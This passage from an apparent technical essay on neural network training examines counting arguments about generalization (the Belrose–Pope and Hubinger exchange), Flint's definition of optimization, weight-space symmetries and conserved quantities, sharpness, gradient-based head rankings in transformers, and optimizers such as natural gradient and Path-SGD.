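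Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so each answer takes about 14.3 bits to specify. Counting all functions equally, fitting the training set takes about 14,200 bits. Belrose and Pope say that the share of those functions with more than 50% accuracy on the other problems is too small for standard tools to compute, but its negative logarithm is easy to estimate at about 614 million bits. If training picked a function at random from those that fit, it would essentially never find one that adds correctly. Trained networks do learn to add, so training does not pick functions this way.

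The poisoned networks show that networks can represent the functions that fail, so an inability to represent them isn't the explanation. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and they reject the principle in general.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that their mistake was to count functions, and that they should only count parameterizations or algorithms. He gave the example of data points that lie on a line. There are many ways to implement the line, since a short program can be padded with parts that do nothing. A naive count includes only one of them, but a huge number of ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

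Suppose a program that computes the line needs 50 specific bits, and one that memorizes the points needs 1,000. Among all programs of 2,000 bits, the line gets a share of at least 2⁻⁵⁰, because the other 1,950 bits can go unused and take any value. Programs that start with the memorized table get only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in total, however their remaining bits set the behaviour away from the points. So although many more functions memorize the points, programs that compute the line outnumber those that start with the table by a factor of at least 2⁹⁵⁰. The proof by Madhow and Wang relies on a similar effect in ReLU networks, where weights that don't affect the output take the place of the unused bits.

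Belrose answered that most readers would take the original argument to be about functions. If it is about weights, then the claim that more weight settings produce one kind of system than another is empirical. It could easily be false, and nobody had demonstrated it. Hubinger was willing to count over the actual weight space but thought we don't understand it well enough to do so effectively. He preferred to reason about simpler substitutes, such as short programs or small circuits. Belrose doubted that conclusions about these would carry over to gradient descent, which works very differently.

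Both sides therefore agree that counting functions equally is a poor guide to what training finds. Hubinger's explanation of why the addition example fails seems right, but "never over functions" is too strong. With the pushforward measure, a calculation over functions gives the same answer as one over weights. The problem is equal counting, which would also mislead over weights if it ignored how they are initialized. Belrose made a similar point in the exchange, preferring the initialization distribution to ordinary volume.

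Belrose is also right that someone has to measure how much of weight space a given kind of network occupies, but even a good measurement would only partly predict the outcome of training. In the experiment with zeros and sevens, random networks that fitted the data were 82.8% accurate, while trained ones were 96.3% accurate, so a prediction based on volume alone would have given the wrong accuracy.

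In the addition example, a uniform count of functions assigns about 614 million bits to a result that training reaches in practice, but the example doesn't show how many of those bits are due to the architecture and how many to gradient descent. Belrose and Pope also note that wider networks usually generalize better, the opposite of what counting functions predicts. Counting weight settings wouldn't have predicted this in Peleg and Hein's experiments either, because extra width helped the trained networks but made almost no difference to the random ones.

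## In which of the three spaces is gradient descent itself a convergent process?

Flint's definition requires the basin of attraction, the disturbances and the target to lie in one space, and the process to act on that space. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint applies this requirement strictly to the example of a computer running gradient descent.

Flint defines the configuration space as the possible arrangements of the atoms that make up the computer. The computer stores its best estimate of a minimum in a known part of its memory and updates it after every step. The basin contains every arrangement in which a working computer is running the algorithm, and the target contains those in which the memory also holds the right answer. Flint doesn't use the space of possible estimates, which for a neural network would be the weight settings, because he wants to study complete systems, not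 an inert part that something outside it is optimizing.

Taken literally, Flint's demand rules out all three of our spaces. But the arrangement of the atoms fixes the weights, and the weights fix the orbit and the function, so each space is a coarser description of the same machine. If we hold the hardware, the program and the training data fixed, comparing basin with target amounts to something like counting memory states. Flint's demand still requires a coarse description to include everything that affects what happens next.

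Flint also gives a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, but its basin doesn't include every possible estimate. He says that the starting estimate can be any number, and that someone can overwrite the estimate while the program runs without changing the answer. The program lowers (x² − 2)² with a step size of 0.001. If we overwrite x with −1, it settles on −√2. If we overwrite x with 0, it stops at once, because the slope there is zero. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step overshoots by more than the last. The edge of the basin depends on the step size as well as the objective.

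### The current point must determine the next

We can test each space by asking whether the current point determines the next one. If training is random, the current point must determine the probabilities of the next one.

Gradient descent on the full training set passes in weight space, because the gradient depends only on the weights and the data. Other methods need extra information:

- Momentum, which keeps a running average of past gradients, adds one number per weight.
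- Adam keeps two running averages per weight. For a model the size of Pythia 31M, the full state has about 91 million numbers instead of 30.5 million.
- Batches drawn afresh at each step add nothing. But if training works through a shuffled dataset, the state includes which examples are left.
- A learning rate that changes on a schedule adds the step number.

The running averages normally start at zero, so the distribution of the starting weights still determines how likely training is to succeed.

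Gradient descent can pass this test even if the weights never stop changing. Suppose a classifier has one weight w and one training example, with loss ln(1 + e^(−w)). Gradient descent increases w forever, and no value of w gives zero loss. But the loss is below 0.01 whenever w is above about 4.6, and training enters that region and stays there. This counts as convergence under Flint's definition, which requires only that the process reach a set of configurations.

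### Swapping hidden units

Gradient descent is also well defined on the quotient by permutations. Swapping two hidden units leaves the loss unchanged and swaps the corresponding entries of the gradient, so swapping before a step gives the same result as swapping after it. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves by induction that this holds for any number of steps of stochastic gradient descent. It explains that the result extends to momentum and Adam, but probably not to learned optimizers.

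*Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (2025) derives the same property from the permutation symmetry of the loss. It adds that if we follow only the interchangeable units, the loss as a function of their weights changes over time, because the other weights are also training. The whole network therefore meets the test, but one layer's units taken alone do not.

The edges of this quotient space, where two units have identical weights, are not a problem for gradient descent. Swapping identical units changes nothing, so both receive the same update, and a network that starts on an edge stays there.

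Any linear symmetry that preserves straight-line distance, such as a permutation, sign flip or rotation, commutes with gradient descent. Adam commutes with permutations and sign flips but not with general rotations, because it scales each weight's step separately. Rescaling stretches some weights and shrinks others, so it doesn't preserve distance and the argument doesn't apply to it.

### Rescaling hidden units

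Suppose the two-weight network f(x) = awx has to learn a slope of 2, so that its loss is ½(p − 2)², where p = aw. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = (2 − p)w and dw/dt = (2 − p)a

which gives

dp/dt = (2 − p)(a² + w²)

The settings a = w = 1 and a = 10, w = 0.1 both compute f(x) = x and lie on the same orbit. Gradient descent raises the slope at a rate of 2 from the first setting and about 100 from the second, so neither the orbit nor the function determines how the slope changes next.

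With steps of finite size, the two settings may differ in whether they reach the target as well as in how fast. At a learning rate of 0.1, the balanced setting comes within 0.01 of the target slope after 11 steps. From the lopsided setting, the slope jumps to 11, then to −71, then to about −2,900, and never converges. So whether f(x) = x is in the basin depends on which weights compute it. In function space, we can say only that a function leads to the target with a certain probability, which depends on how we draw its weights.

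Even successful runs from the same function can end at different functions. Suppose a network computes a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) and has one training example, with input (1, 1) and desired output 2. Two settings compute the starting function x₁:

- With a = 10 and incoming weights (0.1, 0), gradient flow ends near 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.
- With a = 0.1 and incoming weights (10, 0), it ends near 2x₁.

Both results fit the example, but for the new input (0, 1) one network outputs 0.5 and the other outputs roughly 0.

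*Get rich quick* (2024) exactly solves the training of models with a single hidden unit and describes it in function space. The function moves down the gradient of the loss multiplied by a matrix that depends on the incoming weights and on a², the square of the outgoing weight. When a² dominates, the function moves almost directly down the gradient. When the incoming weights dominate, training mostly scales the function up or down before changing its direction.

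Another problem with function space is that it can merge weight settings that train differently. Consider the network with two ReLU units again, and let the target be 2x for positive inputs and −3x for negative ones. The network computes 2 · ReLU(x) if all four weights are 1, and also if a₁ = 2, w₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and w₂ = −1. With all weights equal to 1, the outputs are wrong only for negative inputs, and neither unit responds to those, so the gradient is zero and training never changes the weights. With the other weights, the second unit responds to negative inputs, so training can increase a₂ until the outputs are right. The quotient by rescaling keeps the two settings apart because they lie on different orbits.

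### A conserved quantity closes the gap

In the two-weight network, gradient flow leaves c = a² − w² unchanged, because a² and w² grow at the same rate. We can use c to remove the individual weights from the equation for the slope:

dp/dt = (2 − p) · √(c² + 4p²)

The balanced setting has a c of 0 and a rate of 2. The lopsided one has a c of 99.99 and a rate of 100.01, as before. Given c, the current slope determines every later slope.

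But rescaling changes c, so c isn't a property of the orbit or the function. Together, p and c determine both weights, apart from a sign flip of the pair, so adding c to complete the description restores almost everything that merging the orbits removed.

*Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) derives conserved quantities for many kinds of network. For each hidden ReLU unit, gradient flow conserves the squared length of the incoming weights minus the squared length of the outgoing weights. A two-layer linear network with h hidden units generally has h(h + 1)/2 conserved quantities, while its orbits have h² dimensions. With ten hidden units, that is 55 quantities for 100 dimensions, so the conserved quantities don't fully determine where a network lies on its orbit. The rotations among the network's symmetries produce no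 conserved quantity of this kind, but they commute with gradient descent, so we can safely treat networks that differ only by a rotation as the same network.

*Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) studies more generally when a summary of the weights, such as the product of two matrices, follows its own gradient flow. The rule for that flow may depend on the summary and the starting weights, and conserved quantities provide the necessary information about those weights.

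This does not always work. *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space* (2026) describes earlier theorems about a strong version of the property for products of two matrices. The strong version holds when training starts from "relaxed balanced" weights, for which the matrix of conserved quantities is a multiple of the identity. It fails from other starting weights, at least when both matrices have full rank and the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and output.

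Real training takes finite steps, which change the conserved quantities slightly. In the two-weight network, each step multiplies c by

1 − η²(2 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01 and a slope of 1, c falls by 0.01% per step. Zhao and colleagues similarly bound the change in two-layer linear networks by the square of the learning rate, and *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) notes that random batches also make conservation only approximate. The pair (p, c) still passes the test with finite steps, since it determines both the next p and the next c. But c is no longer a fixed label that we could read off at the start and then ignore.

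Weight decay changes c much more. Under gradient flow with a decay rate of λ, c shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), so unbalanced weights gradually become balanced. Two runs that start from the same function with different values of c therefore follow increasingly similar rules.

Zhao and colleagues find that common initialization methods also confine the conserved quantities to a small range, so gradient flow reaches only a small part of the set of minima. Training rarely starts near the extremely lopsided settings in an orbit.

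### Very wide networks

If a network is wide enough, the function can almost determine its own future. Take m linear hidden units and divide their combined output by √m:

f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ aᵢwᵢx

The slope of this network changes at the rate (2 − p)K, where K is the average of aᵢ² + wᵢ² over the hidden units. With 10,000 units and standard normal starting weights, K usually starts within about 1% of 2 and barely changes during training. If K starts at 2 and the slope rises from 0 to 2, K ends at 2.0004, compared with 4.47 for a network with one hidden unit.

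In a general network, the corresponding quantity is the neural tangent kernel. For each pair of inputs, it describes how correcting the output on one input changes the output on the other. With suitable scaling, the kernel approaches a fixed limit as the layers get wider and stays there throughout training. The current outputs then determine the next ones, so gradient descent becomes a process on function space.

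However, this holds only for typical random starts. If we multiply every aᵢ in the wide network by 10 and divide every wᵢ by 10, the function stays the same but K rises from about 2 to about 100. A fixed kernel is also an approximation, called the lazy regime, in which the network's internal features hardly change. In the rich regime, the features and the kernel both change. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) solves two-layer linear networks exactly, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights of a particular form. In these networks, the relative scale of the two layers controls the transition between the regimes. So even here, we need to know something about the weights to predict what training does to a function.

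### Disturbances

Flint's definition also requires the process to reach the target despite disturbances, and the size of a disturbance depends on the space we measure it in. Suppose we add 0.1 to w in the two-weight network. In the balanced setting, the slope moves from 1 to 1.1. In the lopsided setting, it moves from 1 to 2, which is the target. The disturbance is the same size in weight space both times, but it changes the function ten times as much in the lopsided setting.

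Describing a disturbance only by its effect on the function leaves out how the weights changed. To move the slope by 0.1, we have to change a, w or both, and the choice affects how training continues.

Disturbances also help decide between the three readings of "the target of training" given at the start. Suppose gradient descent without weight decay has reached a slope of 2 with a = w = √2. If we multiply a by 1.1 and divide w by 1.1, the loss is still zero, so training leaves the weights where we put them. One exact weight setting is therefore not a robust target. A particular function isn't one either, if other functions fit the training data equally well. In the example with one training input, we could change the network from 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ to 1.6x₁ + 0.4x₂, and training would leave it there. If we instead change either network's weights slightly so that it no longer fits its training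 data exactly, training with a small enough learning rate restores the fit. Training therefore returns to the set of all low-loss networks.

### Sharpness depends on the weights, and so does stability

Rescaling also undermines some explanations of why trained networks generalize. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh and colleagues argued that rescaling can change how sharply the loss curves around a network without changing its function. In the two-weight network, the greatest curvature at a minimum is a² + w². It is 4 when a = w = √2 and about 400 when a = 20 and w = 0.1, although both settings compute f(x) = 2x. If sharpness can vary this much while performance on new data stays the same, sharpness alone cannot explain that performance.

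The argument holds for sharpness as a property of functions, but the same curvature determines where gradient descent can settle. A minimum is stable only if the learning rate times the curvature is below 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, this product is 0.4 for the balanced minimum and 40 for the lopsided one, where each step multiplies a small error in the slope by about −39. The lopsided minimum has zero loss and belongs to the target, but training won't stay near it.

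Later measures of sharpness are designed to remove the effect of rescaling. Pittorino and colleagues normalize the hidden units before comparing networks, and Miyagawa measures curvature on the quotient space. Under additional assumptions, Miyagawa proves that low quotient curvature limits how steeply a network's output can change around its training inputs. This result concerns the function, so it avoids the objection Dinh and colleagues raised.

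Miyagawa's link between curvature and training is harder to apply because the stability bound is for steps taken on the quotient space. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent takes steps in weight space, and their effect on the quotient depends on which member of the orbit the network occupies, so the bound doesn't automatically hold for these steps.

### Testing gradients on rescaled language models

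*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows how much this matters in trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Kim multiplied each attention head's query matrix by a number and divided its key matrix by the same number, using different numbers for different heads. After checking that the predictions stayed the same, Kim recalculated the gradients. Other tests rescaled the value and output matrices.

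The main results come from 66 tests on individual layers of language classifiers. The average size of a head's gradient changed by a factor of 2.0 to 3.5, while the step that gradient descent would take in the product of the paired matrices changed by a factor of 10 to 23. As in the two-weight network, the product is what affects the outputs, but it doesn't determine its own next value.

Engineers also use gradients to decide which parts of a network matter. In the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling. In a layer with 12 heads, two random sets of three would share 0.75 heads on average, so the ranking depended little on the function. Kim proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as their gradients aren't zero.

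The choice of ranking can affect a model's accuracy after someone removes the heads ranked least important. In the most extreme case, Kim removed 22 heads from a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The rankings before and after rescaling differed on four of the 22. Removing the heads picked by one ranking left the classifier with 50.9% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while removing those picked by the other left it with 94.8%.

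Kim chose these rescalings, and the paired matrices in models people use are closer to balanced. In eight public models, balancing them required factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. Weaker rescalings also did less damage. In 324 tests on one small classifier, the average overlap between the top three heads was 79% with mild rescaling and 51% with aggressive rescaling. But even mild rescaling caused an accuracy gap of 18 percentage points on one task.

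Several corrections made the results agree in all 66 tests. One balanced the matrices before calculating the gradients. Another multiplied the size of each block of weights by the size of its gradient, so that the scale cancels. Kim cautions that agreement doesn't guarantee a good choice, since the same wrong heads can be removed from both versions of a model.

### Optimizers that respect functions

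We can also change the training method so that more of the spaces pass the test. The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari developed in the 1990s, measures the length of a step by how much the outputs change instead of how much the weights change. In the two-weight network, if the inputs have a mean square of 1, this amounts to dividing the ordinary step by a² + w². The slope then follows

dp/dt = 2 − p

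whatever the individual weights are.

Path-SGD (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) scales each weight's step according to the other weights on the paths through it. Here it divides the step for a by w² and the step for w by a². Both weights then change by the same percentage, which depends only on p.

The table shows the slope after one step from f(x) = x towards a slope of 2, with a learning rate of 0.1. People usually add a constant to the natural gradient's divisor to prevent very large steps, a practice called damping.

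| Method | Balanced start (a = w = 1) | Lopsided start (a = 10, w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.210 | 11.011 |
| Adam | 1.210 | 2.020 |
| Natural gradient | 1.103 | 1.100 |
| Natural gradient with a damping constant of 1 | 1.068 | 1.099 |
| Path-SGD | 1.210 | 1.210 |

Adam's first step changes every weight by the same amount, regardless of the size of the gradient, which reduces the discrepancy but doesn't remove it. Only Path-SGD gives exactly the same result from both starts, so the quotient by rescaling is a legitimate space for it as long as no weight is zero. This doesn't extend to the larger family of symmetries in attention heads, where any invertible matrix can mix the coordinates of queries and keys.

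The natural gradient comes closer to making gradient descent a well-defined process in function space, but it needs very small steps and no damping. It also can't help when two weight settings compute the same function but can learn different things. In the example with two ReLU units, the natural gradient can't move the network whose four weights are all 1, because none of its weights affects the outputs for negative inputs. It can train the other network, although both start by computing 2 · ReLU(x).

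The exact natural gradient is also impractical for large models. It uses a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which would have about 930 trillion entries for Pythia 31M. Practical versions simplify this matrix, but Kim warns that common simplifications, such as keeping only the diagonal, can make the results depend on the choice of weights again.
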